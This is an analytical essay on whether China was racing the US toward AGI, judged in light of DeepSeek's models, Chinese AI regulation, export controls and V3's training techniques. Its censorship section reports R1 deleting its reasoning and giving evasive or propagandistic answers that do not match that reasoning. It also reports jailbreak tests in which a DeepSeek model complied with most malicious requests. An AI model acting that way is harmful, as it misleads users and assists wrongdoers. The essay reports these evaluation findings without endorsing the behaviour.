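# Claims that China was not racing on AI, and how they fared after DeepSeek

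## What was claimed, and what would count as a race

A recurring objection to regulating AI in the United States is that China will overtake American companies if they are restrained. In 2023 and 2024, a number of writers, many of them concerned with AI safety, replied that this danger was small. They argued that Chinese developers were years behind, short of advanced chips, and burdened by censorship and regulation, and that Beijing was not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, released two models that came close to the best American ones. Critics took this as a refutation. But the writers had not all made the same claims, and a good Chinese model can refute only some of those claims.

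### The objection

The objection predates ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in May 2026, starts in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that limits on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said, "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

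Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the objection at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, though more mildly than the remark suggests out of context. Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency for AI, asked the witnesses what perils it would have to avoid, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Altman answered that one was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and another was imposing a burden that OpenAI could handle but a start-up could not. Earlier, he had told Senator Lindsey Graham that his company would be "enthusiastic" about an agency to oversee AI, and had agreed that tools like his should need a licence. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about a six-month halt to development, Altman did not mention China. He wanted audits and safety standards, and was not sure what anyone would do after the six months.

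Schmidt objected to the six-month AI pause because it "will simply benefit China", as he said in an April 2023 interview reported by Prakash (2023) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Internet forum users made the same argument more bluntly. DMMF, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that nearly every discussion of a pause they saw included the line "If we don't build AGI, then China will", and that they had never seen anyone seriously challenge it.

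A mistaken belief in a race can also do harm. A 2022 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, published some months before ChatGPT, argued that better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project. It added that without the American rush to build a bomb, the Soviet Union could not have stolen American secrets and built its own so quickly. Transformer's history ends with a similar warning that talk of a race with China may bring one about.

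### The dates that matter

In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to any buyer based in China and restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. Jeffrey Ding, an academic who studies Chinese AI, mistakenly said on a podcast that these export controls covered only military users. The notes to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Race* correct this. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls began. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

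On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, counted more than 30,000 signatories. Most of the replies about China appeared between the letter's publication and the end of 2024. The export controls were already in force, but the people replying had little chance, especially at first, to see their effects.

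DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed a "very competitive" race, and that Trump had therefore been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung" American companies. In May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate again. Asked how far ahead America was, he said "not a huge amount of time", and Fortune (2025) reports that he now wanted regulation that "does not slow us down".

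### Four propositions

The replies to the objection draw on four propositions, and a writer can hold any of them without the rest.

1. The gap claim: Chinese models are far behind American ones.
2. The catch-up claim: China cannot catch up.
3. The intent claim: China's government is not trying to build AGI first.
4. The policy claim: America can therefore regulate its AI companies, or slow them down, without losing its lead.

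A 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, made all four claims. According to *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, China had weak models, no way to obtain the chips for better ones, and no interest in AGI of this kind. The post ended by telling any American company that was speeding up for fear of China that "your concerns are unfounded and you should stop". One commenter accepted the gap claim but rejected the intent and policy claims. He agreed that America would easily win a race under current conditions, but he expected China to carry on alone if America stopped. He compared the claim that China was not racing with the claim that Russia had no plans to invade Ukraine.

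The gap claim is about one point in time, and tests of the models can settle it. The catch-up claim is a forecast, and it means little without a date. According to one answer to DMMF's question, China very likely could not build AGI alone within a year but probably could within a century. The intent claim is about what China's government wants, which tests of models can't measure.

The gap claim can be false even if the intent claim is true. Kyle Chan describes roughly this situation in a 2026 Brookings commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*. Chan writes that DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and agentic tasks, probably with far less computing power, while state policy pushed the industry to get AI into factories, schools and hospitals. If Chan is right on both counts, the gap claim had failed for those tasks, but V3.2's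 scores were not evidence against the intent claim. A government could just as easily be eager to reach AGI first and have poor models.

The policy claim also depends on the others, though less obviously. Suppose the American lead is *g* months and a pause or a new rule causes a delay of *d* months. If Chinese developers keep working at their old pace while American ones stand still, they overtake only when *d* is greater than *g*. A large enough lead therefore supports a short pause whatever Beijing intends. Pause advocates made this argument themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that a six-month pause "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's survey of the 2023 debate, took the argument to its limit, with an ideal pause of 1.9999 years if China is two years behind.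 But the same post admits that nobody may know how large the lead is, or when dangerous AI is about to arrive.

Another argument for the policy claim is that American restraint would slow China too. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for limits on how companies deploy technology, made this argument in an early 2023 talk transcribed by The Singju Post. Raskin said that Chinese developers were often "fast following" American work, and that open models helped them do it. His example was a language model from Meta that leaked onto the internet within days of its release to researchers. If Chinese developers rely on what American developers publish, then publishing less would slow them down, and *g* need not shrink during a slowdown. However, Harris and Raskin were asking for slower public release while research continued at full speed, so their argument supports a halt in training much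 less strongly.

The intent claim does not imply the policy claim. Even if China's government had no interest in AGI, a Chinese company could overtake American ones during a long pause simply by continuing to compete. The policy claim can also be defended without the intent claim. By November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* was basing it on America's advantage in hardware. America had about ten times China's computing power, which the post converts into a lead of one to two years.

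### Racing, following and competing

"Race" can be used so loosely that any two firms selling similar products are racing. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a much stronger sense as the working assumption in Washington, where whoever reaches AGI first is thought to win a permanent strategic advantage. The useful meaning lies between these. An actor is racing to AGI if it deliberately concentrates money, chips and people on building AGI before a rival, even if it doesn't believe the winner's advantage would be permanent.

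| | A government | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to AGI | Concentrates national resources on having AGI before a rival state | Concentrates its own resources on building AGI before other companies |
| Fast following | Helps domestic firms match foreign results and accepts that they arrive later | Matches a leader's results some months later, usually at lower cost, without trying to be first |
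| Ordinary industrial competition | Supports AI as it supports other industries, for growth, exports or security | Competes for customers on price, quality and features |

Heavy spending on AI therefore does not prove that there is a race. It also matters what the money is for and whether anyone is coordinating it. *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 ChinaTalk essay written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, names two signs that would change its sceptical verdict: a radical centralisation of resources by the government or major investors, and a change of tone in their public statements. On centralisation, the Believer argues that Chinese firms would build clusters of 100,000 chips if export controls let them buy the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 by one estimate, enough for several clusters of that size, but that they were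 spread across the country in small and often under-used clusters. The Believer then points to a $47 billion fund for domestic chipmaking, and the Skeptic replies that narrower economic or military aims could justify the money just as well. An unambiguous example of a government race would be the "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI that a commission advising the US Congress called for in late 2024. Garrison Lovely attacked that proposal in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

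Fast following is harder to recognise than the table suggests. A contented follower and a losing racer may release the same models on the same dates, so we cannot distinguish them by their model releases. The label has also covered real disagreement. A commenter on the forum post *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* went back to the 2024 podcast that the writer Gwern had been summarising, in which Steve Hsu discussed a visit to China. Hsu had reported "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, but also national plans to build data centres and make the chips for them. Those plans could fit either a follower that means to stay close or a racer with a long horizon.

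The word "China" needs defining as carefully as "race". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that today's best AI is far from it, but neither man speaks for the Politburo. Ding spent years arguing against the idea that China has a single AI policy directed from the top. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he discusses the bureaucratic, local and corporate interests behind Chinese policy, though he allows that recent reforms of the science ministry could be a step towards centralisation. Official terms can also be ambiguous. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or just "general-purpose AI", so a government document that promotes it may not be promoting AGI.

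### Who claimed what

Some people who played down the Chinese threat did not deny that there was a race. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) wrote that most Chinese language models "lag quite a bit behind", but noted that one of them, Kimi, could match GPT-4 under certain conditions. They made no claim about whether Beijing was racing. Harris and Raskin took rivalry for granted and said they wanted to be sure that America did not lose to China. They argued that reckless deployment at home was the more likely way to lose.

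The sceptics were also not all safety advocates. Ding is an academic, and Karen Hao, his fellow guest on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, is a journalist. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, calls the competition between the two countries real, but in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he dismissed as "complete BS" the idea that China will win if America slows down. ChinaTalk's essay is only about China's intent, not its capability, so a strong Chinese model would not refute its conclusion, though a national AGI programme would.

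### How to score the claims

Each claim gets one of four verdicts: right, wrong, right when made but later overtaken, or too vague to test. The verdict depends on the claim's wording and the evidence available when it was made. Three hypothetical claims from June 2023 show the differences. "Chinese models are two years behind" describes the gap at that date, so if the gap later shrank to a few months, the claim would be overtaken but not made false. "Chinese models will stay two years behind" is a forecast, so the same change would make it wrong, although the evidence available in June 2023 could still show that the author had good grounds for it. "There is no evidence that China is racing to AGI" describes the public record, so the discovery in 2026 of a secret programme would not make it false, but would disprove the stronger claim that China was not racing.

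When a text makes several claims, each gets its own verdict. The policy claim is the hardest to judge because the United States never paused, so nobody can observe what China would have done if it had. It can only be tested indirectly, by looking at how large the American lead was, how much Chinese developers depended on American work, and whether anyone in Beijing was waiting to take advantage of a pause.

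## The 2023 argument that regulation would hold Chinese developers back

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, which Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published in Foreign Affairs on 2 June 2023, disputed Eric Schmidt's claim that regulation was not holding China back. Toner worked at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies emerging technology and security. The three argued that Chinese developers already worked under much stricter rules than American ones, and that those rules could become a real impediment.

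They argued that fear of China should not stop the United States from regulating AI, because that fear rested on "an inflated impression of Chinese prowess". They accepted that it would be bad for a crackdown to cripple American companies while Chinese ones went unrestrained, and they left open whether new American rules would slow innovation at all. They described Chinese laboratories as under heavy pressure to match each American breakthrough. They did not claim that China lacked ambition, and they did not discuss AGI or what the Politburo wanted. Near the end, they allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". They therefore made the gap claim, the policy claim and a cautious version of the catch-up claim, but not the intent claim.

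### The evidence of 2023

In conversations with the authors, Chinese researchers said they thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The authors also put the lag at "years, not months". In an Asterisk interview published the same month, Ding gave a lower figure based on release dates, saying that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about one and a half to two years after it appeared.

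The article gave examples to show how hype had hidden this lag. One was WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021. It had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as GPT-3, and Forbes took the count as a sign of "bigger, stronger, faster AI". But WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of a series of models, which inflated the count, and more parameters help little without more data and computing power. The researchers had also phrased some test questions in ways that made the model look better. Ding added in his interview that no paper or public interface had followed, and that "nobody talks about Wu Dao 2.0" any more.

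Baidu's Ernie Bot, promoted as China's answer to ChatGPT, was a more recent disappointment. At its launch in March 2023, Baidu showed only prerecorded examples, which suggested it did not trust the bot in live conversation. Early users then found that the bot made mistakes in basic arithmetic and translation.

Toner, Xiao and Ding also argued that Chinese developers depended on foreign chips and research. They found 17 Chinese language models that used chips from the American company Nvidia, and only three built with Chinese chips. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, appeared to have used much less computing power than was considered good practice. In August 2021 more than 100 Stanford researchers published a long paper on large general-purpose models. Seven months later the Beijing Academy released a similar survey with almost as many authors, and within weeks a Google researcher found that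 large parts of it had been copied from foreign papers. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and wrote that Chinese progress would probably slow if innovation slowed elsewhere.

### Why an unpredictable model was a legal risk

The regulatory argument began with rules that took effect on 10 January 2023 and covered "deep synthesis", the official Chinese term for using AI to create or edit text, images, sound and video. Providers had to label AI-generated media that might mislead the public, and they could not generate anything that harmed China's image, according to the summary in *China's New Law Limits AI-Generated Media*. In the English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, Article 11 also requires a provider that discovers false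 information made with its service to act promptly to "dispel the rumors", keep records and report to the authorities.

Toner, Xiao and Ding read this provision as making companies responsible whenever their tools contradicted the Party line. That is slightly broader than the text, under which the duty starts only when the provider discovers the falsehood. The practical difference may be small, because the Party has so much say over what counts as a rumour.

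In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of much more demanding rules for generative AI. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, so Toner knew the text closely. The draft made a provider legally responsible as the producer of whatever its model wrote, even though the user chose the question. Everything the model wrote had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be "true and accurate". It could not subvert state power, encourage separatism or include anything that might upset economic or social order.

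A search engine or a social network can meet such demands, at some expense, by deleting forbidden pages and posts. A language model is harder to control because it composes new text on any subject in response to users, and its developer cannot list in advance everything it might write. Developers also do not understand how their models work well enough to remove a single topic cleanly. The article described the available methods as closer to "sledgehammers than scalpels". A company could block too little and risk punishment, or block too much and sell a worse product. The authors expected Chinese companies to lean towards blocking too much, because the consequences of a mistake could be severe. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

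The draft set small fines, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, but it also let the regulator suspend a service, which was a greater threat. After a model gave a forbidden answer, the provider had three months to retrain it not to do so again, which is difficult to guarantee for a system with so many possible outputs.

The requirements for training data might have held developers back even more. Providers had to be able to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the text they trained on. Developers train language models on more web pages than any company could check sentence by sentence, so strict enforcement would have made it hard even to build a competitive model.

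### What the regulators changed

Strict enforcement never came, because the regulators rewrote the draft. On 10 July 2023, five weeks after the Foreign Affairs article, the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 August. In a law firm's note, *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Mark (2023) found their tone "more supportive" of the technology. A comparison of the draft with the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows that the changes went well beyond tone.

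| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Within scope, in the translation by Huang and colleagues | Exempt unless the developer offers a service to the mainland public |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure accuracy and objectivity | Providers take "effective measures" to increase them |
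| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real identities | No such clause; providers sign agreements with registered users |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat by retraining or similar means within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
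| Penalties | Warnings, suspension, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none | Penalties under other laws, or warnings and suspension; no separate fine |
| Political content | Must reflect Socialist Core Values | Must uphold Core Socialist Values |
| Responsibility | Provider answers as producer of the content | Provider answers as producer of the content |

The treatment of research matters most for a forecast about capability. Huang and colleagues translated the draft as applying to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to public services. The Chinese sentence is more ambiguous and may cover only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The final measures made clear that a company or university could train a model and experiment with it without meeting these rules, as long as it did not offer the model to the public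 in mainland China. This moved the political risk from developing a model to releasing it.

The new wording on accuracy also made a great difference, because developers can take measures to make a language model's output more accurate but cannot guarantee that it will always be true. The regulators also added clauses to promote shared computing resources and public collections of training data, but they did not relax the political requirements.

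Ding had predicted this almost exactly. In his Asterisk interview, he said that Chinese regulators often soften their drafts. He expected them to weaken the provisions on training data, but not to stop making companies police political content, which he called "a huge burden". The Foreign Affairs article described the April text as a draft but did not mention his view that its harshest clauses would probably not remain in the final version.

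### Registration in practice

Under the final measures, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator to offer a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through an easier process, registering with a local office. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) notes that live products must also display their model's name and its filing or registration number.

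The register grew faster from 2025. By the end of that year, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so about 300 had done so before then. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, with another 955 apps and functions registered locally, according to a notice of 20 November, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed filing.

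The system let through more than a thousand services, so it clearly was not a de facto ban. But the register lists only successful applications, and the notice does not give the number that failed, the time the others took or the features companies dropped to get through. The count also doesn't measure quality, since mediocre and excellent chatbots get the same kind of registration number.

Some releases did come late. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public only on 31 August 2023, more than five months after its launch event and two weeks after the measures took effect. That was a serious delay in a year when American companies were improving their products every few months. The rules affected foreign companies too. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report of 9 November 2026 that Apple's AI features had completed filing for iPads and laptops, about two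 years after Apple released them in the United States. Commercial and political difficulties may explain part of that delay, which in any case did not hold back a Chinese developer.

### The AI Law that did not arrive

The July 2023 measures were "interim", and a general AI Law seemed likely to follow. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a draft to the national legislature's standing committee during 2024. In April 2024 a group of Chinese universities and legal institutes proposed a model law. It would have required licences only for activities on a "negative list" and simple registration for everything else, to spare the industry excessive compliance costs.

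The government's draft did not become law in 2024 or 2025. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the AI Law had not moved up in priority when the State Council published its annual agenda in May 2025. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who heads the standing committee, promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026).

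The tone then changed. In the preface to its 2026 legislative plan, translated by the National Law Review, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on the AI Law. He wanted AI to run both fast and steadily, like a good horse, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November another official at the agency, Wang Ruomeng, announced faster work on a basic, comprehensive law and on rules for data, computing power and algorithms. He also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. But Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the announcement, noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

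The law's delay is evidence against any forecast that Chinese regulation would keep getting heavier. It does not show that Beijing had stopped regulating, because the interim measures stayed in force and the register kept growing. Officials may have held the law back to protect the industry, because they disagreed about its contents, or because they wanted to see how the technology developed first. Standards for a system's whole life cycle might eventually cover development, which the 2023 measures deliberately left out, as well as release. As of early November 2026, these standards were still only planned.

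### What censorship cost DeepSeek

Some 2023 forecasts were much bolder than the Foreign Affairs article. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would make Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". DeepSeek's R1 was a good test of this prediction because it was both censored and strong.

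The censorship was easy to find on DeepSeek's own website, where R1 would begin to reason about a sensitive question, then delete its reasoning and decline to answer. Three researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 politically sensitive questions to R1, on subjects such as Chinese governance, the economy and COVID-19. Fewer than 2% produced no answer. When the researchers compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers, they found that over 11% of the answers did not match either the reasoning or the question. Siyi Zhou, one of the three, described "soft censorship", in which a user gets an answer, but one that avoids the question or repeats propaganda.

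The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also looked at the same problem when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, was not a disinterested source, since it published the findings with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". But it agreed with the academic researchers that the bias was real.

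The bias did not necessarily make the models less capable. CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and that the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Political censorship should matter least in those subjects, which suggests that something else explains most of the gap. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, argues that censorship distorts the material a model learns from, so that falsehoods leak into subjects other than politics and lower the model's general quality. This is plausible, but neither set of tests isolated such an effect.

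Another CAISI result is hard to reconcile with the trade-off that Toner, Xiao and Ding described. If fear of the censor had forced DeepSeek to restrict its models too broadly, they should have refused too many requests. But when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These requests were malicious rather than political, but a model trained to refuse anything risky would not have complied so often.

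DeepSeek escaped the dilemma partly because of where it applied its censorship. According to ChinaFile, most of the censorship was in the official app and website, although training had left some bias in the model itself that was harder to remove. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it elsewhere. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity released a version that it said was free of the censorship and pro-Beijing bias. Ding had foreseen part of this solution in 2023, when he said that Chinese companies would need an extra stage of censorship after the model produced its output. He considered that stage a heavy burden, but it also turned out to be a way to satisfy the censors without crippling the underlying model.

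Users abroad mostly did not mind the censorship. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report that September. In the second half of the year, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI were consistently among the ten most used developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses want a chatbot to handle orders and cancelled subscriptions, and seldom need it to discuss Taiwan. Several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices, but mainly over data and national security.

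Ding had agreed with his interviewer that censorship would lead Chinese companies away from public chatbots at home and towards business software that consumers rarely saw. That forecast failed. Cao's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) reported that China had 602 million users of generative AI by December 2025, up 141.7% in a year. In November 2026, ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) put the number above 700 million, with strict controls still in place.

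### Scoring regulation and dependence

The claim that China's rules "could prove a real impediment" was right when it was made in early June 2023, but it soon became outdated. The published draft contained demands that no developer of language models could meet. The article's wording was also fair, since it said "could" and limited its judgement to the Party's approach "so far". Five weeks later, most of the impossible demands were gone. The remaining rules still burdened Chinese companies, which had to build filters and prepare assessments, and they delayed the public release of Baidu's chatbot. These burdens did not stop DeepSeek from building a model close to the best American ones.

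In one sentence, the authors went further and wrongly predicted that Chinese developers "will struggle" to make chatbots that respected the red lines and still answered most questions normally. By January 2025, R1 was doing both well enough that hundreds of millions of people saw little reason to avoid Chinese chatbots, even though its answers about Chinese politics were often untrustworthy.

In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding acknowledged that Beijing had relaxed some of the provisions and that Chinese models now beat Western rivals on certain benchmarks. But he argued that information control might still slow the spread of AI through the wider economy, where Chinese companies had long been slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software. The growth in users since then counts against a strong version of this argument, but home use of chatbots is weak evidence about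 whether factories are adopting AI.

The failure of the regulation claim does not refute the article's thesis, and in one respect supports it. If China could require companies to file their models before release and still produce DeepSeek, then rules of that kind need not make a country fall behind in AI. American opponents of regulation therefore can't easily cite DeepSeek as proof that any new rule would do so. But the Chinese rules did not apply to research, so they support the case for American checks before release much better than the case for a halt to training, which would directly restrict research.

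The claim that Chinese developers depended on foreign research was true in 2023. The copied survey, the count of Nvidia chips and Ding's review of 26 Chinese language models from 2020 to 2022 all supported it. Ding found nothing in those models like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to make a model more helpful and less toxic. Most Chinese researchers also worked with American software tools. In a 2021 survey of people in computer vision, only about 3% said they would use Chinese alternatives.

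By 2025 American companies were also borrowing from Chinese ones. Microsoft, Google and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers, and nine of the 15 best open models in one independent ranking were Chinese. That weakens the article's suggestion that dependence could keep Chinese companies from a leading role, at least among models that anyone can download. But Chinese companies may still have depended on American technology. A committee of the US House of Representatives accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models, and James Wang, a technology investor, told ChinaFile that Chinese and American developers were "more or less replicating each other's accomplishments", largely on Nvidia chips. The prediction that China would slow down if others did remains untested, because American companies never slowed down.

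## The 2023 argument that China lacked the chips, and how DeepSeek trained its models

Even if regulators were lenient, a Chinese company might have lacked the hardware to build a strong model. This was the main argument in Eva_B's LessWrong post, which denied that the United States and China were in an AGI race.

Eva_B began with computing power. Training a model like GPT-4 took huge clusters of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Adding more of them was the most reliable way to make a model more capable, and better design helped less. China had no factories that could make such chips, so it had to import either the chips or the machines for making them. The export controls of October 2022 cut off both, and in early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on chipmaking equipment. Eva_B concluded that China could not win a race to AGI and that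 catching up would get harder every year.

Eva_B thought Beijing was extremely unlikely to build its own advanced chip industry. Two state projects in the 1990s had led to a single company, which in 2023 made chips with 55-nanometre technology from the mid-2000s (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Beijing was investigating the officials behind its later chip programme and had cut the budget. But China's chipmakers were already more advanced than this suggests. Allen (2025) said in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, began 7-nanometre production in July 2021.

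Eva_B also expected the Party to prefer narrow, controllable systems for censorship and surveillance, because no developer could fully censor a language model. Eva_B therefore predicted that either Chinese models would stay weak, for lack of chips or by design, or a company would release a powerful model that would cause a scandal, and the government would shut it down.

### The H800 footnote

Eva_B wrote in the main text that China could no longer buy advanced chips abroad, but conceded in a footnote that Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market in March 2023, so the controls were not yet doing much harm.

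The footnote then explains why they would do so later. An H800 calculates quickly but exchanges data with other chips slowly. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many, which must pass intermediate results to each other. If the links are slow, the chips are idle much of the time. Eva_B expected the H800 to work well for models about the size of GPT-3, but to put a "hard limit" on Chinese innovation by keeping China from training anything much larger than the models of 2023.

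Eva_B also mistakenly called the A800 Nvidia's latest product for the West, when it too was a chip for China. Allen explains that Nvidia made it by blowing fuses on finished A100 chips, which slowed their links enough to satisfy the export rules without slowing their calculations. The footnote is roughly right if the H800 is compared with its Western version, the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), gives the speed of the links inside a server as 400 gigabytes per second for the H800, down from 900 for the H100.

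### What readers objected to in 2023

Several LessWrong readers disputed the post in its comments. The one who compared it with Russia's assurances about Ukraine said that Eva_B believed China's statements about what it wanted and ignored its actions. This reader argued that Chinese researchers would not be publishing so much on large language models if China had no interest in them. The reader added that China had 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers despite its backward chip factories, so it seemed willing to make up for low quality with quantity. Another reader replied that China had built most of those machines before the export controls.

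The appeal to revealed preferences was a good reason to doubt that nobody in China wanted to scale up language models. It was weaker evidence about the government, because companies and universities had written the papers and trained the models. Another reader cited a Reuters report that the Chinese start-up MiniMax was about to raise more than $250 million at a valuation of about $1.2 billion. This was also weaker evidence about the government, because it showed what investors wanted.

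The objection that held up best came from a reader, who pointed out that sanctions with delayed effects are reassuring only if AGI is far away and the sanctions last. If AGI might come within a few years, what Chinese companies can do with the chips they already have matters more.

### Training V3 on slow chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip in Eva_B's footnote. Its engineers saved computing power partly through the model's structure. An ordinary "dense" language model uses every parameter to process each token, which is a word or part of one. V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the eight it scores highest. Each of these layers also has a shared expert that processes every token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Zhao and colleagues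 put the computation needed for training at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

If the router in this design keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them are overloaded while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven choices during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The router picks the eight experts with the highest sum *s* + *b*, where *s* is the expert's score for the token and *b* is its bonus. After every training step, the system slightly lowers *b* for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts process the token, but not how much weight their outputs get.

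DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This can double the speed of a calculation and halve the memory it needs, but 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can reduce the precision of all the numbers scaled with it. The engineers therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which in one test caused errors of nearly 2%, so they moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They kept sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit training.

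The slow links between chips were the hardest problem, and the mixture-of-experts design made it worse because each token has to be sent to whichever chips hold its experts. Each DeepSeek server held eight chips. The links inside a server, though slowed, carried about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, while the network between servers carried 50 per chip. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network once per server, and the receiving chip passes it on over the faster internal links.

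Even so, moving the data took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that avoided nearly all of this delay by letting a chip calculate on one batch of data while another batch was in transit. However, 20 of the processing units on each H800 had to manage traffic instead of running the model. The engineers also avoided a common way of splitting a single layer's work across several chips, because it needs fast links between them.

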